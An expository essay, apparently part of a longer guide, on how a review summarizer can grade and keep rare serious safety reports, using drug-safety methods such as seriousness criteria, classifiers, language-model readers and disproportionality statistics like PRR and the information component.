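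A single suspected case of a serious, unexpected drug reaction is enough to trigger a report to regulators. If the reaction occurs in a clinical trial and is fatal or life-threatening, the company should notify regulators within 7 calendar days and send a fuller report within 8 more. For other serious, unexpected reactions, the limit is 15 days. To report a case, the company needs an identifiable patient, a suspect drug, an identifiable source and a serious, unexpected event. In trials, it also needs a reasonable suspicion that the drug was the cause.

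"Unexpected" means the product information doesn't describe a reaction of that nature or severity. Serious reactions that are already documented don't normally need the fast route, unless they become notably more frequent. This makes sense for a regulator, who has the product information. A traveller choosing a hotel has no such document, so a hazard that 50 earlier guests reported is still new to her. A summarizer should therefore copy the test for seriousness but not the one for expectedness.

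EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) contains the current rules for medicines already on sale. It took effect in the European Union in March 2026 and uses the same criteria for seriousness and the same 15-day limit. A company that isn't sure whether a reaction is expected should treat it as unexpected.

### Events that get attention without statistics

Regulators also search their databases for *signals*, meaning information that suggests a medicine may be causing a particular harm and that should be investigated. They usually set priorities using statistics such as disproportionality, which shows whether a reaction makes up a larger share of reports on one drug than on others. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) makes an exception for a short list of *designated medical events*. EMA's *Signal management* describes these as inherently serious and often medicine-related,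 and says they deserve attention "irrespective of statistical criteria". The list had 62 items when EMA released it in 2016. *EMA Releases List of Medical Events for Pharmacovigilance Monitoring* (Mezher, 2016) names anaphylactic shock, blindness, liver failure and pancreatitis among them. Staff use a separate list of "important medical events", which had nearly 8,000 terms at the time, to help classify reports as serious.

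The short list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, even severe ones. Suppose 100,000 people take a drug for a year. If a condition affects 1 person in 100 every year, about 1,000 of them will develop it by coincidence, so five reports are almost no evidence against the drug. If the condition affects one person in a million, we would expect only 0.1 cases by coincidence, and five reports are alarming. For a rare condition that medicines often cause, even the first report can justify an investigation, and waiting for enough reports to run a statistical test would delay it.

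Similar coincidences happen at hotels. A guest at a large resort will occasionally die of a heart attack in bed, which is little evidence against the resort. Mild stomach upsets are also common on holidays abroad. A developer can guarantee attention only to reports of harm that the hotel could plausibly have caused, and leave the heart attacks and stomach upsets to a later comparison with other hotels.

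A 2024 comparison casts some doubt on whether such a list changes much. It covered 4,520 signals that regulators, researchers and others had communicated between 1986 and 2020, of which 919 concerned events on the EMA list and 3,601 concerned other events. Signals for listed events had a median of 15 supporting reports, compared with 20 for unlisted events. The median delay between the first report in the global database and the communication of the signal was about ten years for both groups. If people had been acting on the first one or two reports of a listed event, both medians for listed events should have been much lower. The researchers concluded that the list may not be having its intended effect.

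This is a weak test of the list, because many of the signals came before its publication in 2016 and the data weren't limited to Europe. The global database may also have held more reports than the people who raised the signal had seen. But the results show that a grave type of event doesn't automatically get a quick response. Good documentation had a much stronger association with speed. When reports included details such as the patient's age, the dose and the time before symptoms began, the median delay was two years for listed events and three for the others. The better reports may have come from cases that were clearer anyway.

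A severity grade has to affect which reports the summarizer keeps. Labeling a report "hospital stay" is useless if the next step still keeps only the five most frequent themes. The system should also save details along with the grade, such as the date, the diagnosis and what the guest had eaten, because whoever examines the warning later will need them.

### A list for reviews

Four grades are probably enough for hotel and product reviews. Letters are safer than numbers, because numbers tempt people to do arithmetic with them.

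| Grade | What the reviewer reports | Hotel example | Product example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting injury or assault, or a hazard that could cause one of these | Food poisoning that put a guest in hospital | A heater that caught fire |
| B | Harm that needed a doctor, or a threat to someone's safety | Food poisoning that a doctor treated in the room | A lotion that caused a rash needing prescription cream |
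| C | A substantial loss or unhygienic conditions, without injury | Theft from a room, a smell of sewage | A freezer that failed and spoiled the food |
| D | Discomfort or disappointment | Noise at night, cold coffee | A scratched table |

Grade A covers the severe warnings. It includes more than the three examples Tripadvisor gave for its safeguard, and would include the hospital stays at the Riu Palace. The grade depends on the most serious thing in the review, so a review by a guest who loved the beach but broke her hip on a loose stair is grade A, whatever her star rating.

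If a guest leans on a balcony rail, feels it give way and steps back in time, the event is not serious under the criteria of ICH E2A, because nobody was hurt. The rules for marketed drugs recognise near misses, such as a medication error caught before it reaches a patient, and some countries require companies to report them. A hotel summary has more reason to include near misses, since the next guest may lean on the same rail. A workable rule is to grade a near miss by the harm that could easily happen if the hazard is still there. The loose rail on a fifth-floor balcony would be grade A, and a wobbly bedside table grade D.

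Second-hand reports are harder to use. "We heard that a woman on our floor went to hospital" describes a grade A event, but the reviewer didn't see it, and three other guests may have heard about the same woman. EMA treats such reports as incomplete and asks companies to try to confirm that the patient exists. An online username alone isn't enough to show that a person is real, and "a few patients experienced" can't be counted as a case until someone can identify the patients. A summarizer can't phone the guest, but it can record the source separately from the grade. The report then stays at grade A but is marked as second-hand and isn't added to the number of guests who say they were in hospital. The system should also store the number of reports separately from the number of people affected. For example, a guest at the Occidental Caribe wrote that half of her 68-person wedding party had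 fallen ill, which is one report about some 34 people.

When a guest writes that a waiter assaulted her friend, the review is also an accusation against someone who hasn't had a chance to answer it. The grade should reflect what the reviewer alleges, without judging whether it is true. In drug safety, companies likewise keep the reporter's own words, avoid adding inferences and record their own assessment separately. A developer who waited for a conviction before grading a report would lose nearly all reports of assault. The harassment reports at Kaia Coracesium show where the boundary between grades is hard to draw. Jokes and gestures from staff would probably be grade B. An employee who follows a guest's daughter up the stairs to the family's room could be a danger to her, which is a good reason for grade A.

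### Using the grades to choose what stays

The simplest way to use the grades is an absolute rule that every grade A report bypasses sampling and ranking. In the invented hotel example, all five hospital reports would reach the writing step, no matter how many guests mention the beach.

The rule becomes less useful as the number of reviews grows. Suppose that even at well-run hotels one review in 2,000 contains a grade A report, because some accidents aren't the hotel's fault and some reviewers exaggerate or post on the wrong page. The chance of at least one such report is then 39 per cent for a hotel with 1,000 reviews and 99 per cent for a hotel with 10,000. If each report produced a public warning, almost every large hotel would have one, and travellers would learn to ignore them. The EMA list avoids this because a listed event is investigated, not automatically judged. A summarizer can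 likewise make sure that a person or a separate checking step examines every grade A report before it decides what to publish. Five independent reports of hospital stays should normally go into the summary, but a single vague report may need a comparison with other hotels first.

Another option is to give each grade a weight and multiply it by the number of reports. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests how language models answer medical questions, scores the harm from missing information from 0 to 4 and multiplies this by up to 4.0 for the most urgent emergencies. Weights of this size can work well in a score, but they are far too small for choosing themes. If grade A counts 10 and grade D counts 1, the five hospital stays score 50 and the 120 complaints about noise score 120. The weight for grade A would have to be above 24 for the hospital stays to come first. At a larger hotel with 1,000 noise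 complaints, it would have to be above 200 if there were still five hospital stays, and above 1,000 if there were only one. A weight large enough for every hotel would always put grade A first, so it would in effect be an absolute rule.

Compressing the counts reduces this problem. If the score is the weight multiplied by log₂(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of reports, then 1,000 noise complaints with a weight of 1 score 9.97, and five hospital stays with a weight of 10 score 25.8. Even one hospital stay scores 10, slightly more than the noise complaints. But the developer still has to choose the weight and the formula, and neither is as easy to explain to a traveller as "we always check reports of hospital stays".

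### Multiplying severity by frequency

Engineers multiply such scores in a well-established method called *failure mode and effects analysis*. They list the ways a system can fail and score each failure for occurrence (how often it happens), severity (how bad the result is) and detectability (how likely it is to go unnoticed). The product of the three scores is the *risk priority number*. In the radiotherapy version described in the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), each score runs from 1 to 10. *Standards and Safety* (2026) applies the method to a particle accelerator component, using scores from 1 to 4, and counts a risk as acceptable if the product is below a threshold.

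A developer might be tempted to rank the themes in hotel reviews this way. At the larger hotel, the hospital stays would get 10 for severity and 1 for occurrence, and the noise would get 2 for severity and 10 for occurrence:

| Theme | Reports | Severity | Occurrence | Severity × occurrence | Severity × number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at night | 1,000 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 2,000 |
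| Hospital stay | 5 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 50 |

The noise comes first in both calculations, although the hospital stays have the highest possible severity. Adding detectability could reverse the order. With detectability scores of 9 for the hospital stays and 2 for the noise, the hospital stays would lead the first calculation by 90 to 40. But whether the warning is kept would then depend on one more estimated number. The scores are also only ranks, so a severity of 10 isn't five times as bad as a severity of 2, and multiplying the scores doesn't measure an amount of harm. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* cautions that its scores are experts' ordinal ratings, not directly measured risks.

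The method works better for its original purpose, comparing failures of the system. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted it to clinical summaries written by a language model. A panel of eight experts drew up 14 failure modes and five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Multiplying the three scores, which is the standard way to combine them, gives a number from 1 to 125. Reviewers applied the failure modes and scales to 36 discharge summaries that GPT-OSS 120B had generated from the records of four patients at the Geneva University Hospitals. Four patients are too few to show how often each failure happens in practice, but the study shows that people can use such a framework, and the reviewers reached good agreement on severity and detectability.

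For the invented hotel, the failure to score would be "the summary leaves out a hospital stay". Its occurrence is the share of summaries with this failure, not the number of sick guests. In the earlier example, only 13 per cent of warnings survived all the steps, so the failure would happen 87 per cent of the time. It would score 5 for occurrence, 5 for severity and probably 5 for detectability, because someone who reads only the summary can't see what is missing. The product is 125, the maximum. Leaving out the noise would score 1 or 2 for severity, so its product would be much lower. Multiplication can therefore help a developer decide which fault to repair first, even though it is a poor way to decide which themes to keep.

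A table of grades can also limit the influence of numbers. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) grades errors in clinical notes written by GPT-4 into five levels of harm, from minor to catastrophic. The level depends on the outcome and on whether one patient or several are affected, and the number of patients can raise it by only one step. Inconvenience is "minor" for one person and "significant", the next level up, for several. A severe injury with quick recovery is "considerable" for one person and "major" for several. If a hospital stay counts as such an injury, five of them are "major", while a million complaints about noise are still only "significant".

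Asgari and colleagues then combine the level of harm with the likelihood of the error in a matrix. They call an error rate below 1 per cent "very low". If a developer used the prevalence of hospital stays, 0.5 per cent, in place of the error rate, hospital stays would fall in the lowest band, and their rarity would again count against keeping them.

Their results also show why grading is worth the effort. The doctors found 1,712 omissions and 191 sentences with invented content. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. Only 17 per cent of the omissions were major, compared with 44 per cent of the inventions, but there were so many more omissions that 286 were major, compared with 84 inventions.

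### Who should set the grades

A company that earns money from bookings has a reason to keep grade A small, and so do the hotels. The developers may not have this motive, but they may not know that a faulty gas heater can kill. EMA's practice is a better model. An expert working group coordinated its long list, and EMA's *Inclusion/exclusion criteria for the “Important Medical Events” list* (2020) sets out the criteria. For hotels, the group should include people who know about food hygiene, fire safety and sexual violence, along with travellers who have reported such harm. Publishing the list lets outsiders object if harassment or hospital stays are missing.

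The group can test its wording by having several people grade the same reviews independently. If they disagree about the loose balcony rail, the criteria need another example. In the Geneva study, raters agreed more in the second round than in the first about which failures the summaries contained. Two doctors checked each clinical note and a senior clinician settled disagreements, though all the researchers worked for the company developing the system. A language model can apply the finished criteria to thousands of reviews, but the group needs to test separately how well models agree on grades.

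The criteria also need a rule for cases where a grader is unsure between two grades. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which grades errors in clinical notes partly by whether a competent doctor would act differently, tells graders to choose the lower grade in such cases to avoid inflating the study's results. A system that decides what reaches travellers should probably choose the higher grade, since checking a harmless report takes a few minutes and ignoring a real one could lead to a death.

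### Harm that nobody foresaw

Any fixed list will miss something, but a list of outcomes will miss less than a list of hazards. A group that listed hazards before hotels had electric scooters would not have thought of battery fires in the luggage room. The outcome "a guest went to hospital" covers the battery fire, an unknown parasite in the pool and causes that doctors haven't identified yet. The grades above therefore start from what happened to the guest, as ICH E2A does for patients.

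A summarizer can still miss new hazards that haven't hurt anyone yet. ICH E2A allows medical judgement about events outside its criteria, and a summarizer can have a similar catch-all question: would a sensible traveller who read this review change hotels or take precautions? Many reviews about noise would also pass that test, so passing should send a report to a further check without automatically making it grade A. EMA describes its list as a safety net, not a comprehensive list of terms, and keeps it under review. The group responsible for hotel grades could likewise meet twice a year to review the reports that only the catch-all question caught and add new examples.

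Some harm is visible only across several reviews. Suppose six guests who stayed in the same wing over a month each mention a headache, and one of them blames the wine. Each review is grade D on its own, but together they could point to a carbon monoxide leak. A system can notice this only if it also counts minor complaints and compares them with what guests report elsewhere.

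## Finding the serious reports in the text

The severity grades are no use until the system has found the reports they apply to. An obvious shortcut is to look only at the angriest reviews. Suppose a guest at the invented hotel posts this one with four stars:

> Lovely beach, and the staff couldn't have been kinder. Our son was on a drip for two nights after Tuesday's buffet, but we'd still come back.

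### Why stars and sentiment are poor guides

A filter that kept only one-star reviews would miss this guest's report. It would also let through many reviews unrelated to danger. In *Auto-Detection of Safety Issues in Baby Products*, Bleaney, Kuzyk and colleagues (2018) labeled 50 randomly chosen one-star Amazon reviews of baby products, and only 16 per cent mentioned a safety issue.

Average ratings don't reveal dangerous products either. Bhat and Culotta (2017), in *Identifying leading indicators of product recalls from online reviews*, looked at baby products that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had recalled. The recalled products averaged 3.8 stars, compared with 4.1 for the others, and nearly half of their reviews gave five stars.

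Sentiment scores fail for a different reason. The words that signal danger often carry no sentiment. A tool like VADER would count "lovely" and "kinder" in the sample review as positive, and "drip" probably has no score. Winkler, Abrahams and colleagues (2016) found in *Toy Safety Surveillance from Online Reviews* that the words typical of toy hazards overlap little with sentiment dictionaries, and that sentiment analysis raised more false alarms than a list of danger words. According to *Using General-purpose Sentiment Lexicons for Suicide Risk Assessment in Electronic Health Records*, most of the words that best distinguish suicide-related clinical notes also carry no sentiment in the standard dictionaries.

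Ratings can still help as one clue among several. *Automated extraction of product feedback from online reviews* (2019), a Virginia Tech dissertation, reports that using star ratings along with danger words improved hazard detection.

### Danger words

Researchers build lists of danger words, which they often call "smoke words", from texts that describe known harm, such as injury and recall records. A program picks out the words that are much more common in these texts than in ordinary reviews. The program then scores each new review by the smoke words it contains, and people read the reviews with the highest scores.

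Virginia Tech's *Researchers mine online consumer reviews to identify unsafe toys* (2015) describes how Winkler's team used the method on toys. The team used the CPSC's recall and injury data and scored reviews from a collection of over a million posted on Amazon between 1999 and 2014. The rankings did significantly better than chance, but most of the top-ranked reviews were still false alarms. According to Bleaney and colleagues, 39 per cent of the top 400 reviews described real safety issues, while Bhat and Culotta note that only 16 of the top 100 mentioned an injury. Both figures can be right, because a review can report a hazard, such as a loose battery cover, that hasn't injured anyone.

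A keyword list containing "hospital", "poisoning" and "vomiting" would give the sample review a score of zero. The developer could add "drip", but the list would then also flag reviews that complain about a dripping air conditioner. Bleaney and colleagues give the example of "screaming", which a parent might use to describe a child in pain or a child having fun.

The dissertation found that a program chose danger words far more efficiently than people did. It also describes how a list tuned so that most of its flags are real can miss several important hazards. Looser matching, which also accepts near-matches to the listed terms, finds more of them but raises more false alarms.

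### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labeled examples how strongly each word or phrase points to a hazard. The simplest kind gives every word and pair of words a weight, adds up the weights in a review and turns the total into a probability that the review reports a hazard. If enough of the labeled hazard reports mention a child on a drip, the pair "a drip" gets a high weight and "dripped all" doesn't.

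Few reviews report a hazard, so training examples are scarce. To avoid labeling by hand, Bhat and Culotta used 2,010 complaints about children's products from the CPSC's website SaferProducts.gov as examples of danger, and random five-star reviews from a collection of 915,446 Amazon reviews as examples of safety. Their first classifier treated "Pampers" as a sign of danger, because 91 per cent of the training texts that mentioned the brand were complaints. A hotel classifier could make the same mistake with "buffet" or "Cape Verde".

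To correct this, they ran the first classifier on all the Amazon reviews. It flagged only 2 per cent of those that mentioned Pampers, but 29 per cent of those that contained "very dangerous". They then trained a second classifier that gave more weight to phrases like "very dangerous". On 448 reviews they had labeled by hand, *precision* (the share of flagged reviews that report a hazard) rose from 73 to 86 per cent, and *recall* (the share of hazard reports that the classifier flags) rose from 78 to 83 per cent.

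In a more practical test, Bhat and Culotta checked whether the classifier could give early warning of a recall. They ran it on 7,318 reviews of 86 recalled products, and it flagged 204. For 45 per cent of the products, at least one flagged review was written before the recall. Some of these early reviews described the defect that led to the recall, such as a faulty front wheel on a stroller. But a flag doesn't confirm a hazard, and the classifier would also flag some reviews of products that never needed a recall, so the 45 per cent probably overstates how useful the warnings would have been.

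Newer classifiers build on models such as BERT, which represents each word in the context of its sentence, so it can learn to tell a child's drip from a leaking tap. Maharana and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting reports of unsafe foods in consumer product reviews*, linked 1,297,156 Amazon food reviews to American food recalls. Only 5,149 reviews, or 0.4 per cent, were of recalled products. BERT did best at identifying reviews of unsafe food, with a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.71, so it missed 29 of every 100 such reviews. They also found words similar to those in recall notices in more than 20,000 reviews, mostly of products that were never recalled. They suggest that many more products may have needed investigating, though some of those reviews may have used the words harmlessly.

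### Why rare reports bring many false alarms

Suppose 400 of 100,000 reviews report a hazard, about the same share as in the food study. A classifier finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

| | Report a hazard | Don't report one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360 | 996 | 1,356 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 98,604 | 98,644 |
| Total | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

Only 27 per cent of the flags are real, even though the classifier is rarely wrong about a harmless review. In general, if *p* is the share of reviews that report a hazard, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless reviews that the classifier wrongly flags, then

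precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

As *p* falls, false alarms make up more of the flagged reports. A published precision therefore applies only to collections with a similar share of hazards. In Bhat and Culotta's hand-labeled test, 22 per cent of the reviews reported a hazard, and their figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the others. If only 0.4 per cent of reviews reported a hazard, the same error rates would reduce precision from 86 per cent to about 8. The actual precision would probably be higher than that, because the researchers had used words like "hurt" to find some of their test reviews, which made the harmless ones unusually hard to distinguish from the hazard reports.

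Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even more misleading. The classifier in the table is 98.96 per cent accurate, but a program that never flags anything would be 99.6 per cent accurate. In a real test, reported in *Waldo*, Desai, Tiyyala and colleagues (2025) ran three classifiers on 10,000 Reddit posts about a cannabis product, 335 of which described an adverse event. The simplest, based on word counts, was 97 per cent accurate but missed 293 of the 335.

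Investigators differ in how many false alarms they will tolerate. One CPSC investigator told Bleaney and colleagues that at least half the flags had to be real, while a former Health Canada investigator would have accepted one real flag in ten. When the researchers ran their best classifier on 100,000 new reviews, 33 of the 50 highest-scoring reviews reported a safety issue, which met both standards. Negation caused some of the errors, as when a parent wrote that a product "never had mold".

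A summarizer can tolerate more false alarms than an investigator. At the invented hotel, the classifier in the table would flag four or five of the hospital reports and about ten harmless reviews, which a person could read in 15 minutes. If a second reader, human or machine, keeps 95 per cent of the real reports and throws out 90 per cent of the false alarms, 342 real reports and about 100 false alarms remain from the 100,000 reviews, a precision of 77 per cent. But the second reader never sees the 40 real reports that the classifier missed, so the classifier should flag generously.

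### Language models as readers

With a language model, a developer can skip the training and write the severity grades into the prompt. The model reads one review and returns a grade, the exact words that support it, the number of people hurt and whether the reviewer was there. For the sample review, a good answer would be grade A, the quote "on a drip for two nights", one child hurt and a first-hand account.

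The guest doesn't mention a hospital, so the model has to infer it, and the prompt should allow for that. For *GASCADE*, Jamil, Dabad and colleagues (2025) had annotators label 2,000 posts from cancer forums to train models to extract the drug, the reaction and its severity. Annotators could assign a severity only if the post explicitly mentioned an outcome that regulators class as serious, such as a hospital stay. They labelled emotional words such as "unbearable" separately, which keeps intensity apart from seriousness. The rule is easy to apply, and the annotators agreed well, but it would probably give the boy on the drip no severity at all.

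The test closest to the hotel example comes from the UK Health Security Agency. *Review GIDE* (Laurence, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,069 Yelp restaurant reviews, labeled for symptoms of gut infection under rules from the agency's epidemiologists. The best model, Mistral-Large, was given only a prompt with five examples. It found 95 per cent of the illness reports, and 89 per cent of its flags were correct. A smaller classifier trained for the task found 88 per cent, and 84 per cent of its flags were correct, on a smaller test set. Non-standard spelling did not affect the score of another model, Llama-3.3.

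The wording of the prompt did matter. Depending on the model, the best and worst combinations of prompt and examples differed by 7 to 22 points on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. A developer therefore needs hand-labeled reviews to test prompts on, and should repeat the test after changing the prompt or the model.

All 3,069 reviews had already passed a keyword filter, which removes more than 99 per cent of Yelp reviews. This keeps false alarms down. Mistral-Large wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of the harmless reviews that passed. If fewer than 1,000 of 100,000 reviews pass, that is at most 74 false alarms. But the filter also removes any serious report that doesn't contain a keyword, and the 95 per cent recall figure leaves those reports out.

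A sample of the discarded reviews can contain no hazards even when many serious reports have been lost. If a developer reads 1,000 of them and finds no hazard, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Among 100,000 reviews, that would be 300 lost reports, most of the 400 in the example. It is safer to run a model on every review once, when the guest posts it, and store the result.

Desai and colleagues got much worse results from a language model, GPT-3.5, which found 51 per cent of the adverse events in their Reddit posts. Only 30 per cent of its flags were right. Their best classifier found 96 per cent of the events, and 94 per cent of its flags were right. However, the classifier had been trained on posts from the same collection, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2025. The classifier's false alarms included second-hand stories from friends and posts about relief from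 symptoms, such as a body "not aching". On posts from 20 other cannabis forums, it flagged 28,832, and annotators confirmed 215 of a random 250 (86 per cent).

The British study is more relevant to a current summarizer, though its models are also behind those of 2026. Its main task was to detect illness, not to distinguish mild illness from severe, so a developer who wants severity grades still has to test for that. UKHSA describes the work as exploratory and says the method could one day help target investigations.

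### What the FDA found with case reports

Drug regulators have a similar reading problem, with millions of case reports instead of reviews. In 2024, staff at the FDA and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested whether small language models could summarize individual reports from the agency's adverse event database. They compared the results with 26 expert-written summaries.

In one report, a 60-year-old man injected tirzepatide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss. Half an hour later he had a rash and his throat closed. He went to the emergency department, received treatment and recovered. The summary by Gemma 2B, a very small model, incorrectly included a hospital admission. A hospital stay makes an event serious under the regulators' criteria, but an emergency department visit alone doesn't. This reaction already counted as serious for medical reasons, but in a milder case the invented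 admission would have changed the classification. The summary also described the injection as his first dose, which appears to be a guess.

The team tried two automatic checks. In the first, they looked for words to which the model had assigned a low probability, on the theory that these would be guesses. They found no useful pattern, even in an entirely invented answer. In the second, they used another program to extract the drugs, symptoms and outcomes from both the report and the summary, and compared the results. This revealed real differences, but the program missed some key events. The team still had to read the summaries by hand, and found that every model sometimes skipped or misrepresented important parts of a case.

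Current large models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a hotel system can easily guard against them by making the model quote the words that support its grade. An ordinary program can check that the quote appears in the review, and a second reader can then quickly see, for example, that "went to the emergency department" doesn't support "hospital stay".

The FDA has since given its staff Elsa, a language model tool that can summarize adverse events, among other tasks. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) covers the launch of version 4.0. The agency states that the models don't train on data that companies submit, which protects confidential information but doesn't make summaries more accurate.

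### Duplicate reports

The mother in the sample review might post her story on two sites, and her husband might write his own review. The system would then have three reports of one sick child. Drug safety has the same problem when a patient, a doctor and a company all report one case. Duplicates matter most when the numbers are small. Two extra reviews hardly matter among 600 that praise the beach, but they make five hospital stays look like seven.

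A program can easily find identical texts. To find differently worded reports of the same case, it has to compare details such as the date, the child's age, the meal and the length of the illness. Guests who fall ill in an outbreak will share many of these details too, so a system that deletes similar reports could delete the best evidence of it. It is better to keep all the reviews and record that three of them probably describe one case.

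### Fake reviews and malicious claims

A competitor can invent a case of food poisoning, and a guest can threaten to report one unless the hotel refunds the stay. The writing style won't reveal which reports are fake. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor machines could distinguish fake product reviews written by language models from real ones. Deleting every report that looks suspicious would therefore remove honest warnings and leave well-written fakes.

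A second reading can establish what a review claims, but only follow-up can establish whether the event happened. New York City's health department did both in a pilot project with Yelp, described in *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases* (Harrison, Jorder and colleagues, 2014). Software screened about 294,000 restaurant reviews over nine months and flagged 893. An epidemiologist read all 893 and found that 499 (56 per cent) described an event consistent with foodborne illness. Many of the others were easy to dismiss, such as "I didn't get sick at all after my meal".

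Of the 499 reviews, 468 were about recent illnesses or gave no date, and diners had reported only 15 of these to the city. The department set aside 339 in which only one person was ill without signs of certain kinds of poisoning, and asked the people who wrote the other 129 for a telephone interview. The software would have missed the sample review, which contains none of its main keywords ("sick", "vomit", "diarrhea" and "food poisoning"), and the department would have set it aside because only one person fell ill. Only 27 reviewers completed an interview, but through those interviews the department found three unreported outbreaks in which 16 people fell ill. Inspectors found several food-handling violations at each of the three restaurants.

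Even an honest reviewer can blame the wrong restaurant for an illness. Laurence and colleagues point out that gut infections take between a few hours and several days to cause symptoms, and that people tend to suspect restaurant food more than other food. The New York interviewers therefore asked what each person had eaten in the three days before falling ill. They never obtained laboratory results to identify the germs.

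People who file a complaint on SaferProducts.gov have to identify themselves and the product and supply photographs up front. The CPSC vets the complaint, sends it to the manufacturer for comment, and publishes it in about 15 working days. A booking site could similarly check that the guest stayed at the hotel, ask for the dates and a letter from the clinic, and invite the hotel to reply. But a booking record proves only that the guest was there, and a missing letter is weak evidence that the guest wasn't ill. Four out of five reviewers whom New York asked for an interview never gave one, though some of them had surely been ill.

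An unverified report should therefore keep its grade. Verification also takes time. In New York, the median time between a review and the department's first contact with the reviewer was eight days. If a hotel's summary omitted the report while the site waited for a reply, a week's worth of new guests would arrive without a warning.

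## Comparing report counts with a background rate, as drug regulators do

A system that finds five reviews reporting a hospital stay still has to work out whether five is a lot, because even at a well-run hotel a guest will occasionally fall ill or break a leg. Drug regulators have the same problem with every medicine, so they compare the reports on one medicine with the reports on all the others.

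Most of these reports are *spontaneous*, meaning a doctor, pharmacist or patient suspected a medicine of causing harm and chose to report it. The European database, EudraVigilance, holds 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million cases, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The American equivalent is FAERS, which the FDA is merging into a single system for all the products it regulates.

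Such databases don't show how many people took a medicine without a reaction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer* that FAERS reports therefore can't provide an incidence, the share of patients who have a reaction. Five reports could come from 1,000 patients who took the medicine or from a million, and nobody knows how many other patients had the reaction and didn't report it. Regulators rely instead on disproportionality, which needs only the reports.

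A review site has slightly better data, because guests who had no trouble also write reviews. But it counts only the guests who wrote reviews, not everyone who stayed. Even a booking site that counts its own customers has no count of the guests who booked through a tour operator.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a developer compares the invented hotel with 200,000 reviews of other hotels, 100 of which report a hospital stay:

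| | Hospital stay | No hospital stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hotel | *a* = 5 | *b* = 995 | 1,000 |
| Other hotels | *c* = 100 | *d* = 199,900 | 200,000 |
| Total | 105 | 200,895 | 201,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the share at this hotel by the share elsewhere:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 0.5% / 0.05% = 10.

The frequency ranking put noise far ahead of the hospital stays, by 120 reviews to 5. If 24,000 of the other hotels' reviews also complain about noise, the share of noise complaints is 12 per cent in both groups, which gives noise a ratio of 1. The hospital stays have a ratio of 10, so ranking by ratio puts them well ahead of noise.

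A high ratio shows that a theme is unusual, not that it is harmful. If 40 guests mention the peacocks in the hotel's garden and only 20 reviews of other hotels mention peacocks, the PRR is 400. The developer should therefore grade the reports first and calculate ratios only for the serious harms. Grades can't replace the ratio, because they measure only seriousness. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) points out that an event's seriousness has no obvious connection with the probability that the medicine caused it.

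The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*) = *ad*/*bc* = (5 × 199,900) / (995 × 100) ≈ 10.0.

For rare events, the two ratios are almost the same, because *b* is nearly as large as *a* + *b*. The odds ratio has a convenient formula for its 95 per cent confidence interval, which shows how much the result could vary by chance:

exp[ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)].

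The square root comes from the random variation in the four counts. A count of *n* typically varies by about √*n*, or 1/√*n* of its size, so its logarithm has a variance of about 1/*n*. The logarithm of the odds ratio is ln *a* + ln *d* − ln *b* − ln *c*, and its variance is the sum of the variances of the four terms. For the invented hotel, the interval runs from 4.1 to 24.7. The term 1/5 makes up 95 per cent of the sum under the square root, so collecting millions more reviews of other hotels would barely narrow the interval.

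Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the usual thresholds. The odds ratio test requires the lower end of the interval to be above 1 and at least three reports, or sometimes five. One common rule for the PRR requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports and a chi-square value of at least 4, which means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital stays pass both tests, with a chi-square value of about 30.

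### Shrinkage

A small hotel can get a very high PRR by chance. If one of its 20 reviews reports a hospital stay, the share is 5 per cent and the PRR is 100. Sorting hotels by PRR would put many such hotels above the one with five hospital stays in 1,000 reviews. *Shrinkage* corrects for this by pulling ratios based on little data towards 1.

The *information component* (IC) does this using the number of reports we would expect if hospital stays were equally common at all hotels. For the invented hotel, this expected count is

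*E* = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) = 1,000 × 105 / 201,000 ≈ 0.52.

The shrunken version of the IC adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count:

IC = log₂[(*a* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5)] = log₂(5.5 / 1.02) ≈ 2.4.

An IC of 0 means there are as many reports as expected, and each extra point doubles the ratio of actual to expected reports. The added 0.5 lowers this ratio from 9.6 to 5.4 for the invented hotel and from 99 to 2.9 for the hotel with 20 reviews, so the invented hotel now ranks first.

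The IC also has a lower bound, IC025, which has to be above zero for a flag. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a class of diabetes drugs, gives an approximate formula:

IC025 = IC − 3.3 × (*a* + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (*a* + 0.5)^(−3/2).

For the hospital stays, this gives about 0.9. Oracle's *Information Component computations*, a software manual page, warns that such approximations are slightly too low when counts are small, but the error doesn't change any result here.

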